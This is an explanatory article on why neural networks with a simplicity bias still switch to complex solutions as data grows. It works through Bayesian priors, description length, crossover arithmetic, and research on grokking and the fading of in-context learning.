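# Why a preference for simple solutions still lets complex ones win as data grows

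## What do loss, complexity and a preference for simplicity mean here?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning algorithm to fit data with simple functions. It resembles Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that accounts for the facts. Two families of theory express that advice mathematically. Bayesian theories give complicated explanations a low initial probability, and compression theories penalise them for the length of their description. Researchers have found a bias of this kind in neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

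Yet networks do end up with complex solutions, sometimes after learning a simple one. A network can learn a short rule and then, with further training, replace it with a large store of memorised answers. Complex solutions can win mostly because the preference for simplicity penalises them without ruling them out. Given enough data, a complex solution that predicts well enough can overcome the penalty.

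### One network, two solutions

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a tiny network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 66 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 67. Clocks work the same way with 12, so four hours after ten is two. The researchers randomly split the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers into a training set, used to adjust the network's weights, and a test set, used only to check its answers.

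At least two different settings of the network's 3,216 weights get the training pairs right. One works like a lookup table, storing an answer for every training pair and doing no better than guessing on the rest. The other places each number at a point on a circle, adds the angles, and reads the answer from where the total lands. This method works for every pair, including those absent from training. It is also short, needing only five neurons and 20 weights for perfect accuracy when Pearce and colleagues supplied the circle in advance.

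A *solution* is one way of producing outputs that a network could implement. Papers in this field also call it a "strategy", "predictor" or "hypothesis". The lookup table is a *memorising solution*, which stores particular training items, and the circle is a *general solution*, which also works on items absent from training. Many settings of the weights can implement the same solution, and a real network may be partway between two solutions. Pearce and colleagues observed a network moving between solutions in an easier task, where the correct label depended on only the first three digits of a string of thirty. Early in training the network used all thirty digits. Later the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits shrank smoothly towards zero, although accuracy on the test strings jumped.

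### Loss as the length of a message

For each input, a network of this kind produces a probability for every possible label. *Loss* is the average penalty per example for poor prediction. The standard penalty, log loss, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If p was 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. For 1/4 it is 2 bits, for a blind guess among 67 answers about 6.1, and for a confident 0.99 about 0.014. (Software usually takes the natural logarithm, and the unit is then the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

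Bits are a sensible unit because the penalty is the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and a copy of the network, and the sender must send the labels. A good code gives short codewords to the labels to which the network assigns high probability. *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (2013) states that, by the Kraft inequality, any probability distribution defines a code in which an outcome of probability P takes −log₂ P bits.

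Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. Sending the sequence unencoded takes 10,000 bits. If a predictor gives 0 a probability of 0.8 at every place, each 0 takes 0.32 bits and each 1 takes 2.32, for a total of roughly 7,200 bits. The reduction of about 2,800 bits measures how much regularity the predictor has captured, and on that basis Grünwald treats learning as data compression.

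### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Selecting on loss alone would always favour the solution that fits the training data best, even if it is a lookup table. Bayesian reasoning also considers a solution's *prior*, its probability before any data come in. The solution's *likelihood* is the probability it gives to the observed labels. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives, up to a scaling factor common to all candidates, the *posterior*, which is the solution's probability given the data. The ratio of two solutions' posteriors is their *posterior odds*.

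Suppose two solutions predict a yes-or-no label. The simple one gives each label a probability of 1/2 and has a prior of 1/8. The complex one always gives the correct label a probability of 1 and has a prior of 1/64. After two examples, the simple solution's likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, and the complex one's is 1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/32 for the simple solution and 1/64 for the complex one. The posterior odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, even though it fits the data much worse.

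In bits, the multiplication becomes addition. A prior of 1/8 is a charge of 3 bits and a prior of 1/64 is a charge of 6. The plain solution costs 3 + 2 = 5 bits, the elaborate one 6 + 0 = 6. A lead of one bit is a factor of two in the odds. In general:

total cost in bits = complexity cost + n × loss

Here n is the number of distinct training examples, and the *complexity cost* is the full penalty a solution gets for being complex. A solution's total is n times its loss, plus its complexity cost, and the solution with the lowest total has the highest posterior. Because n multiplies only the loss, more data can change the ranking of solutions.

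### The charge for complexity

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the same trade-off as a two-part code. The sender chooses the model that makes the whole message shortest, describes it, and then sends the labels with its help. A model with a longer description is chosen only if it saves more on the labels than the description adds. Grünwald illustrates this with curve-fitting. A straight line through scattered points takes few coefficients to describe but leaves large errors to send. A curve of high enough degree passes through every point, so there are no errors to send, but it takes many coefficients to describe. The shortest message usually comes from a curve between these two extremes.

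*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) sets the length of a hypothesis at −log₂ of its prior probability, so a solution that takes K bits to describe has a prior of 2⁻ᴷ. Each further bit halves the prior because it settles one yes-or-no choice, and an even-handed prior splits its probability equally between the two answers. Ten extra bits therefore make a solution 1,024 times less probable before any data are seen. A "preference for simplicity" means only this difference in prior probability and does not imply any taste or foresight in the network.

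The preference for simplicity is also a preference between individual solutions. There are 2ᴷ strings of K bits, so long descriptions far outnumber short ones. Complex solutions together may therefore hold as much prior probability as simple ones, even though each holds very little.

The number of bits needed to describe data depends on the language of the description. The textbook measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant, however long the data. Grünwald argues that this does not settle practical cases, because no program can find the shortest description of every dataset, and because with small samples the choice of language may still decide which hypothesis is preferred. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Some run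 a compression algorithm on a network's outputs, and others measure the size of its weights or estimate how many of its parameters affect its output. These substitutes may not rank two solutions in the same order.

### Evidence that networks have the preference

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the prior of a network that reads seven binary digits and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of this kind, about 3 × 10³⁸. They filled the weights with random numbers a hundred million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. A given simple function came out far more often than a given complex one. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity, estimated with a Lempel-Ziv measure related to the methods that compress computer files. But the number of functions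 grows with complexity almost as fast as the probability of each one falls, so the network was about as likely to produce a complex function as a simple one.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the random weights from a wider distribution, and trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. On the other 64, the network with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no bias, picking at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training half, did no better than chance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and saw performance change with it. However, they recorded each network when it first got every training label right, so the comparison excluded simple solutions that fit slightly worse. Performance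 also fell as the bias weakened on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), but those networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation.

The preference for simplicity also depends on how a network is designed. Earlier work traced it largely to the activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its input. The usual curve, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built on that work by using an algorithm to search for better curves for each task. The search found almost nothing to improve for image classification. For regression (predicting a number instead of a category), data in tables and small arithmetic tasks, the new curves raised accuracy or shortened training, and the better networks for regression and tables tended to implement more complex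 functions. When images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either one was enough to identify the label, the ReLU network relied on the digit alone. These were all simple networks, and large modern designs may already offset the bias in other ways. Even so, a preference for simplicity that helps on average can hurt performance on a particular task.

### Two switches in opposite directions

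*Grokking* is a delayed rise in test accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. They gave it half of all the equations for division modulo 97, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn the arithmetic only from the equations. The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps of training. It improved very little on the other half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Test accuracy took longer to rise when there was less training data. In a task on permutations of five objects, with about 25 to 30% of the equations in the training set, each further cut of 1% lengthened the median time by 40 to 50%. *Weight decay*, a training penalty on the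 size of the weights, more than halved the data that the network needed compared with most other adjustments. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, so any explanation of grokking based on the penalty must also account for that run.

Researchers have since found grokking well beyond arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which involves no neural network. But it is fragile, and Pearce and colleagues could make it disappear by changing the model's size, the weight decay or the amount of data.

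The opposite switch concerns *in-context learning*, the use of examples in the input to handle a task without any change to the weights. Researchers had mostly assumed that a network which acquired this ability would keep it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers for long enough to test this assumption. Each input was a row of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. During training, one of the eight always matched the ninth, so the network could copy its label. Every character also kept the same label throughout, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters. To tell the two methods apart, the researchers tested the network on rows with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works, and on rows with no match, where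 only memory works.

Accuracy on the reassigned labels rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy from memory rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. The model had gained the ability to handle new tasks from context and then lost it as training continued, a pattern called *transience*. Earlier experiments with identical settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million. The ability faded at every network depth they tried, and more gradually when there were more characters to memorise. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading, at least over the training times they tested. They did not test large language models.

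Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced transience in three artificial settings. The memorising solution there stores the T distinct tasks in the training mixture and uses the context to infer which one applies. The general solution allows for any task that the same source could have generated.

Grokking takes a network from a memorising solution to a general one, and transience does the reverse, as Singh and colleagues noted. In both cases the switch comes when the network already answers its training examples correctly, and a penalty on large weights helps the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network should learn the general solution at all, let alone first, if memorising nearly always gives better performance on the training tasks. The general solution appears despite its worse fit and later gives way despite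 being simpler, so neither a rule that the best fit always wins nor a rule that the simplest solution always wins can explain both changes.

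## When does a better fit repay a higher complexity cost?

Suppose a complex solution predicts better than a simple one. The complex solution has a smaller prior, but each new example makes it a little more probable relative to the simple one. Bayes' theorem gives the number of examples it needs to become equally probable.

For two competing theories, MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes the theorem as a ratio:

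P(complex | data) / P(simple | data) = [P(complex) / P(simple)] × [P(data | complex) / P(data | simple)]

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum, in which the prior odds become minus the difference between the two complexity costs. If the examples are independent, each solution's likelihood is a product with one factor per example, and its logarithm is −n × loss. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore n times the *loss gap*, which is the simple solution's loss minus the complex one's. Adding the two parts gives

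log₂ (posterior odds for the complex solution) = n × loss gap − difference in complexity cost

Here n counts distinct examples. The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, so if neither the costs nor the loss gap changes with n,

crossover point = difference in complexity cost ÷ loss gap

In the previous section's yes-or-no example, the simple and complex solutions had costs of 3 and 6 bits and losses of 1 and 0 bits per example. The crossover point is the 3-bit difference in cost divided by the 1-bit difference in loss, or three examples. The complex solution is still behind after two examples, but it leads by 2 to 1 after four and by 1,024 to 1 after thirteen.

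The same result holds for a two-part code, which encodes the model and then the data. On a graph of message length against the number of examples, n, each solution is a straight line that starts at its complexity in bits and rises by its loss with each example. The simple solution's line starts lower but climbs faster, so the two lines cross exactly once.

Wurgaft and colleagues use an equation of the same form for their transformers, except that evidence accumulates in proportion to training time raised to a power less than one. They describe the likelihood as eventually "flooding" the prior. Slower accumulation delays the crossover, possibly by a lot, but cannot prevent it as long as a loss gap remains.

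### A preference is not a verdict

Bayesian learning favours simplicity through the prior, before the data are taken into account, so the simplest solution need not have the highest posterior probability. Grünwald notes that compression methods implement a precise form of Occam's razor even though the model they select may become more complex as data accumulate.

He makes the point in reply to critics who ask what use simple models are in a complex world. He describes the razor as a strategy, "choose simple models at small sample sizes", rather than a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. A Bayesian who reads a prior of 2⁻ᴷ as a real degree of belief might not accept that description, but the arithmetic is the same under both readings.

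The prior contributes the same number of bits regardless of the number of examples. If it favors the simple solution by 10 bits, that advantage is 1 bit per example with ten examples, 0.1 with a hundred and 0.001 with ten thousand. The advantage per example falls as 1/n, while the loss gap per example stays the same.

This argument holds only if the complex solution has a nonzero prior probability that stays the same as n grows. A prior of zero is an infinite penalty that no amount of data can offset. Grünwald shows why the prior must stay fixed, using models that predict each binary digit from the digits before it. If we can pick a new code for every sample size, we can always pick one that gives short descriptions to models long enough to reproduce the whole sample. The method then selects a memorised copy of the data at every n.

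The choice of a fixed code affects when the crossover happens more than whether it happens. Grünwald reports that, for a wide variety of models, any fixed code that gives the data-generating source a finite length eventually selects that source. The sample size required depends on the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that the constant limit on the effect of switching languages also holds for whole two-part messages under universal codes, but the constant may be large, and a guaranteed crossover may therefore require more data than anyone has. For example, if two measures of simplicity disagree by 1,000 bits about the difference in complexity between two solutions whose losses differ by 0.001 bits per example, their crossover points are a million examples apart.

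### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The simple solution gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its loss is exactly 1 bit per toss. The complex solution gives heads a probability of 0.6, so its loss is 0.737 bits for each head and 1.322 bits for each tail. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.971 bits per toss, so the loss gap is about 0.029 bits per toss.

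If the complex solution has an extra fixed penalty of 10 bits, it breaks even after about 344 tosses (10 ÷ 0.02905). After 100 tosses it has typically saved only 2.9 bits, and the odds against it are still about 137 to 1. After 1,000 tosses it has typically saved 29 bits, and the odds in its favor are more than 500,000 to 1.

The crossover takes so long because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time looks much like a fair one, so the better solution needs about 34 tosses to gain one bit. For a 90% coin, the correct rate saves 0.53 bits per toss and makes up the same 10 bits after about 19 tosses.

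More data favours a more complex solution only if that solution predicts better. Suppose that a third solution gives heads a probability of 0.7, when the coin lands heads 60% of the time. It correctly favours heads, but its average loss is 1.0035 bits per toss, slightly worse than the fair-coin solution's, because its loss is so large when the coin lands tails. On average, it would fall further behind with every toss, even if its complexity cost were zero.

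The loss gap must also persist on new data. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) measured both parts of the message for small networks that predict strings of symbols. In one task, each string was a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The researchers started with a network that predicted these strings perfectly and took 139 bits to describe. From there, they ran an evolutionary search for networks with low loss and a low penalty on the sizes of the weights. The search produced a 460-bit network that encoded the training strings in 1,498 bits, compared with 1,532 for the original.

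The new network thus needed 321 more bits to describe and saved only about 34 bits on the training data. If the saving had reflected a real pattern, roughly nine and a half times as much data would have offset the extra bits. But the network was no better on the test strings. It even gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred, which made the loss infinite, so the researchers had to adjust its probabilities slightly to get a finite score. The saving came from accidents of the training sample, and more data would not have reproduced it.

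Abudy and colleagues also found a case where a simpler network won over a better, more complex one. The task used correctly nested parentheses and brackets, and a perfect network took 579 bits to describe. A search that minimised the full two-part message replaced it with a 327-bit network. The replacement's test loss was 2% above the best possible, but it needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total message was shorter. At that rate, the perfect network would need around 29 times as much data to offset its extra 252 bits. This estimate assumes that no shorter perfect network exists, and it may be too high, since the relative gap was wider on the test strings than on the training strings.

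### The charge for a free parameter

The 10 bits in the coin example were arbitrary. In practice, someone who suspects a biased coin does not know the rate beforehand and must estimate it from the tosses, which makes the rate a free parameter. The standard estimate from statistical theory is that describing a free parameter takes about half of log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tosses.

One way to derive the complexity cost is to ask how precisely a sender should state the rate. An estimate from n tosses of this coin typically misses the true rate by about 0.49/√n, which is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. Stating the rate much more finely than this wastes bits on digits that the data cannot support, while rounding it to about this precision adds less than a bit to the encoded length of the tosses. That leaves roughly √n distinguishable rates between 0 and 1, and specifying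 one takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. Grünwald compares this with a cruder scheme that sends the exact number of heads. There are n + 1 possible counts, so that scheme takes log₂(n + 1) bits, about twice as many.

MacKay obtains the charge without mentioning messages. A model with a free parameter must spread its prior probability over all the values that the parameter might take. When the data arrive, most of those values turn out to predict badly, and the probability placed on them is wasted. He approximates the probability that the whole model gave to the data as

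best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The *Occam factor* is the width of the range of parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range that was possible before. The coin's rate could initially be anything from 0 to 1, and after n tosses the plausible range is around 1/√n wide. The logarithm of that ratio is −½ log₂ n, the same penalty as before. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay describes bits and Occam factors as complementary languages.

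The Occam factor penalises complexity even when two theories have the same prior. MacKay illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number adds a fixed whole number to the last. Another is that each number comes from the last by a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. Both can reproduce the sequence exactly. The adding theory has 101 possible starting numbers and 101 possible steps, so it gives the sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic theory spreads its probability over far more settings and gives the sequence about 2.5 in a trillion. The odds therefore favour the adding theory by forty million to one, or about 25 bits. A single further observation could overturn these odds, because the adding theory predicts that the next number is 15 and the cubic theory predicts −19.9.

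Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, extended the charge to models with any number of parameters. His rule is to choose the model with the largest value of

log likelihood − ½ k log n

where k is the number of free parameters. Statisticians now call this the *Bayesian information criterion*. Schwarz proved that what the formula leaves out stays bounded as n grows, and the omitted part includes the logarithm of the model's own prior probability. This is the earlier point about the prior in another form: its total contribution is fixed, so for large samples Schwarz could drop it.

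### Why half of log n is too little to stop the crossover

If the penalty for the biased-coin solution is ½ log₂ n bits instead of 10, and its rate is set at the true value of 0.6, the savings equal the penalty when 0.02905 × n = ½ log₂ n. This happens at about 119 tosses, when both sides are roughly 3.4 bits. The crossover comes earlier than the 344 tosses needed with the fixed 10-bit penalty because ½ log₂ n is still small at that stage, and it doesn't reach 10 bits until n passes a million.

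The figure of 119 is only a rough guide. A rate estimated from the tosses would fit them about 0.7 bits better on average than the true rate does, and the formula omits a constant of similar size.

Each time the amount of data quadruples, the penalty per parameter rises by 1 bit and the total savings quadruple. At 10,000 tosses, the penalty is 6.6 bits and the savings are about 290 bits. At a million tosses, the penalty is 10 bits and the savings are about 29,000 bits. Adding parameters delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. A solution with 100 free parameters and the same loss gap would need about 25,000 examples to overtake the simpler one. Only a penalty that grows in proportion to n, such as the penalty for a lookup table with an entry for every example, can match the growth in savings.

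The penalty grows with the sample size because a free parameter also fits noise. Suppose the coin is fair. The observed share of heads will still differ a little from one half, and fitting the rate to that difference gains about 0.7 bits on average, however long the tossing continues. Akaike's earlier rule sets the penalty at 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) per parameter at every sample size. In about 16% of long runs of a fair coin, the chance gain exceeds that penalty and the rule selects the biased-coin model. Further tossing does not reduce this share. Under Schwarz's rule the share is about 0.2% at 10,000 tosses and continues to fall. Schwarz noted that his rule favours small models more strongly than Akaike's once there are eight or more observations.

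The formula's assumptions fit neural networks poorly. Schwarz proved it for independent observations and a well-behaved family of models, and Grünwald warns that the approximation in general holds only when k is much smaller than n. The clock-arithmetic network in the previous section did not meet that condition, with 3,216 weights and at most 4,489 examples. Many of a network's weights may also have little or no effect, so counting them all would overstate its complexity. MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, applied these ideas to networks using an effective number of parameters that depends on the data. Watanabe's free energy formula, which a later section covers, keeps the log n and replaces k/2 with a number suited to such models.

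### Three solutions and two changes of lead

A network usually has more than two possible solutions. Suppose there are three, with fixed complexity costs of 0, 10 and 60 bits and losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85 bits per example. The table gives the total message length for each, with the shortest in bold.

| Examples (n) | Simple: 0 + 1.0n | Middle: 10 + 0.9n | Complex: 60 + 0.85n |
|---|---|---|---|
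| 50 | **50** | 55 | 102.5 |
| 100 | **100** | **100** | 145 |
| 400 | 400 | **370** | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **910** | **910** |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,810 | **1,760** |

The middle solution is 10 bits more complex than the simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example, so the simple solution leads until n = 100. The complex solution is 50 bits more complex than the middle one and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it takes the lead at n = 1,000. It draws level with the simple solution at n = 400, but the middle solution is then 30 bits ahead of both.

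A middle solution may never have the shortest message, even if it is a reasonable compromise between fit and simplicity. If this one had a complexity cost of 45 bits, its message would not become as short as the simple solution's until n = 450, and the complex solution would already have had the shortest message since n = 400. Whether learning passes through an intermediate stage therefore depends on the complexity costs and losses of all the solutions.

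The succession of selected models need not end, either. Grünwald considers noisy data that follow the exponential curve eˣ over a limited range, with only polynomials as candidates. No polynomial equals the curve, but higher-degree ones can approximate it more closely. Each increase in degree reduces the loss by less than the one before, so it takes more data for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity. The selected degree keeps rising with n, and the selected polynomial converges on the true curve. Simple polynomials are still the right choice for small samples, even though the source is more complex than any candidate.

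### Why real crossovers are blurred

A crossover is gradual, even when every example saves exactly the average amount. MacKay points out that an ideal Bayesian predicts by averaging over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, rather than choosing one. Moving from odds of 9 to 1 against a solution to 9 to 1 in its favour takes a saving of about 6.3 bits. In the three-solution case, that requires about 63 examples around the first change of lead and 127 around the second, where the loss gap is half as large.

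Sampling noise also makes the crossover less sharp. The complex solution's gain of 0.029 bits per toss is only an average. With the rate set at 0.6, it gains 0.263 bits on each head and loses 0.322 on each tail. The typical deviation from the average is about 0.29 bits per toss, ten times the average. A short run of tails can cancel the gains from many tosses, and near the crossover the lead may switch several times.

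With a fixed penalty of 10 bits, the 60% solution overtakes the fair-coin solution on average at 344 tosses. After 200 tosses, it is already ahead in about 14% of runs, because those runs contain at least 128 heads. The fair-coin solution still leads in about 15% of runs after 600 tosses, and in about 2% after 1,000.

With enough tosses, noise no longer hides the savings from a better fit, because the expected savings grow in proportion to the number of tosses, n, while the noise grows only in proportion to √n. Multiplying the number of tosses by 100 makes the expected savings 100 times larger but their typical deviation only 10 times larger. Grünwald gives the general result, which follows from the law of large numbers. If the examples are independent and come from a fixed source, the predictor with the lower expected loss will, with probability 1, eventually need fewer bits, by a margin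 that grows in proportion to n.

For the same reason, chance shifts a crossover at a larger n by a smaller fraction of its value. At 344 tosses, the typical deviation in the savings is about 5.3 bits, and the savings take about 183 tosses to grow by that much. Chance therefore typically shifts the crossover by about half its value. If the complexity penalty were 1,000 bits instead of 10, the crossover would come at about 34,400 tosses and the typical shift would be about 1,800 tosses, or 5%.

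## Why does memorising cost more as the dataset grows, and how does that explain grokking?

A store of ten memorised answers is simpler than almost any rule for addition, but a store of ten thousand probably is not. On a small dataset, then, the rule is the more complex solution. When a network groks, it gives up its memorised answers for the rule, which fits the crossover result that more data helps a complex solution overtake a simple one. Grokking seems to contradict that result only if we treat the store as complex at every dataset size.

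### A table grows with every example

The clock addition from the first section, now modulo 113 instead of 67, has 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. The receiver already has the inputs, so a table for n training pairs is a list of n answers, about 6.82 × n bits long. A rule that works for every pair has the same length whatever n is.

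Suppose the rule takes 5,000 bits to describe. At 6.82 bits per example, the table reaches that length at about 733 examples. With 100 examples, the table takes only 682 bits and is much simpler than the rule. With all 12,769, it takes about 87,000 bits, more than 17 times the length of the rule.

The 5,000-bit figure is an illustration, so 733 examples is not a measured threshold. A 500-bit rule would take fewer bits than memorising after about 73 examples, and a 20,000-bit rule after about 2,930. A rule longer than 87,000 bits would always take more bits than memorising, because the task has too few pairs.

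Because a + b equals b + a, a table could store one answer for both orders. This makes little difference when n is small, because a random sample of a few hundred pairs contains few mirror images. The crossover would move from 733 examples to about 755. The table would still grow with the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) characterises memorisation in this way, as a description that gets longer with the dataset however simple the underlying regularity is.

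### Two ways to enter the table's cost

The table's bits can go into either part of a two-part message. If the model contains the table, it has a complexity cost of 6.82 × n bits and no loss. If the model instead gives each of the 113 answers a probability of 1/113, it takes almost no bits to describe, but its loss is 6.82 bits per example. The totals are the same, as the table below shows (complexity cost first, then total loss, in bits).

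| Examples (n) | Stored table | Uniform guessing | 5,000-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 682 + 0 | 0 + 682 | 5,000 + 0 |
| 733 | 4,999 + 0 | 0 + 4,999 | 5,000 + 0 |
| 3,831 | 26,128 + 0 | 0 + 26,128 | 5,000 + 0 |
| 12,769 | 87,087 + 0 | 0 + 87,087 | 5,000 + 0 |

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about lookup tables in general. A lookup table moves all the information in the labels into the model, so it compresses nothing.

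Calculating with probabilities gives the same answer. There are 113ⁿ possible tables for n examples. If they all have the same prior, each has a prior of 1/113ⁿ, and the one table that matches every label gives those labels a likelihood of 1. The uniform model has a prior close to 1 but gives the labels a likelihood of 1/113ⁿ. Prior times likelihood is therefore about 1/113ⁿ for both the matching table and the uniform model.

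Which solution looks complex depends on whether we compare the rule with the uniform model or the stored table. The rule is more complex than the uniform model but fits the data better. It is 5,000 bits longer and its loss is 6.82 bits lower per example, so the formula from the previous section puts the crossover at 733 examples. The stored table fits as well as the rule, but becomes more complex than the rule at the same number of examples. "The complex solution won by fitting better" and "the simple solution won" therefore describe the same event. After the crossover, each new example multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 113.

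### The cost in weights

These totals show which solution has the shorter description, but not whether training will find it. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) derives a sharp switch from a similar trade-off in a simplified model, but offers it only as a hypothesis about transformers. An explanation of grokking also needs a mechanism that moves a network from the solution with the longer description to the one with the shorter description.

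Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay supplies this force. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities. Once the network gets every training answer right, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 makes the right answers more probable and lowers the loss. Larger logits generally need larger weights. Weight decay discourages large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares, which is the square of the *parameter norm*. Training settles where the two effects balance.

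Varma and colleagues call a solution more *efficient* if it produces logits of a given size with a smaller parameter norm. If a memorising solution and a general one both fit the training data, training can lower the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other, while keeping every training answer correct. If the general solution is more efficient, test accuracy rises as this happens. Pearce and colleagues saw signs of this shift in their task with thirty-digit strings, where the training loss rose slightly just before the network generalised, as training traded a little fit for smaller weights.

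Varma and colleagues list three ingredients for grokking: the network must be able to learn both a general and a memorising solution, the general one must be more efficient, and it must be slower to learn. Because of this difference in learning speed, the network memorises first and switches later, a delay that efficiency alone would not produce.

They checked in a small simulation that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. It had two fixed sets of answers, a general set that was correct everywhere and a memorising set that was correct on the training data but confidently wrong on the test data. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss, controlled only the strength of each set. At equal output, the memorising set had twice the norm of the general set. To make the general set grow more slowly, the researchers made each strength the product of two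 adjustable numbers, one of which started at 0.005 for the general set and 1 for the memorising set. Each number changes at a rate proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows growth.

The test loss stayed high at first and fell after the general solution began to grow, around step 2,500. When the general solution had twice the norm of the memorising one instead of half, the test loss never fell. When both solutions learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss. The simulation shows that the ingredients can produce grokking, but not that real networks have them, because the researchers built them in by hand.

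Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the role of speed in real transformers learning division modulo a prime. For each network size, they measured how long the network took to generalise and how long it took to memorise an equal number of random labels. Small networks generalised faster than they memorised and showed no delay, even when they had ample room to store the training set. Larger networks memorised faster and grokked. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal correlated almost perfectly with the size at which grokking became consistent (a rank correlation of 0.988), although it was typically about 48% too high.

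### Measuring the cost of each solution

Varma and colleagues explain why the general solution should be more efficient by considering what happens when the training set gains one example. If the network already predicts the new label, it doesn't need to change. Otherwise, it must increase its parameter norm to fit that label. A general solution predicts nearly every new example, so its efficiency should not depend on the dataset size n, whereas a memorising solution has to change for nearly every one, so its efficiency should fall as n grows.

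To test this, they trained one-layer transformers that each contained only one of the two solutions. For the memorising solution, they used random labels, which left no rule to learn. For the general solution, they trained on large datasets of addition modulo 113 and kept networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method, a version of the circle method in the first section. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, which sets the initial weights, and compared networks whose logits for the correct answer were about the same size. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, whereas the norm of the general ones stayed flat.

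Efficiency varied a lot between seeds around these averages, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some general ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that many mechanisms can implement the same solution with different efficiency, and that the initial weights determine which one training finds. For example, a network may use any of several sets of frequencies for the trigonometric method.

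Random labels are also an imperfect stand-in for memorised real ones, because a network learning real sums may pick up part of the rule while it memorises. So Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained the same network on both kinds of target. Their transformers learned to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores, computed by a fixed rule, for aligning two short strings of DNA letters. Each target also included four random bits, which the network could only memorise. With small datasets, it learned the tables and the random bits at about the same pace. With larger ones, it fitted the 36 scores first, and the random bits took longer to memorise as the dataset grew. Near the size at which the networks began to generalise, adding examples could even reduce the number of updates needed to fit the whole training set. Extra examples could not speed up a pure lookup table,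 so the networks were probably using a partial rule to fit their training data.

Song and Ye found that memorising also uses up storage capacity. Their transformers could memorise at most about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, each extra answer modulo 113 takes up the capacity of nearly nine parameters. Memorising also became much slower as a network filled up. According to their fitted curve, a network needs about 37 passes through the data to memorise random labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise labels that fill half. Song and Ye measured capacity and training time rather than norm, but the capacity used and the time needed both rise with the number of stored answers.

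### Norm is not description length

The argument about norm has the same structure as the argument about bits, but norm and bits are different quantities. In a summary of their work, DeMoss and colleagues point out that a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complex than one whose weights are all 1, although its norm is ten times as large. The norm a solution needs also depends on the network's design. Pearce and colleagues found that their modular addition network did not generalise, even with weight decay, unless at least one of its two weight matrices was split into a product of two others. Without the split, the general solution needed large weights. Weight decay therefore favours the general solution only if the network's design allows that solution to have a small norm.

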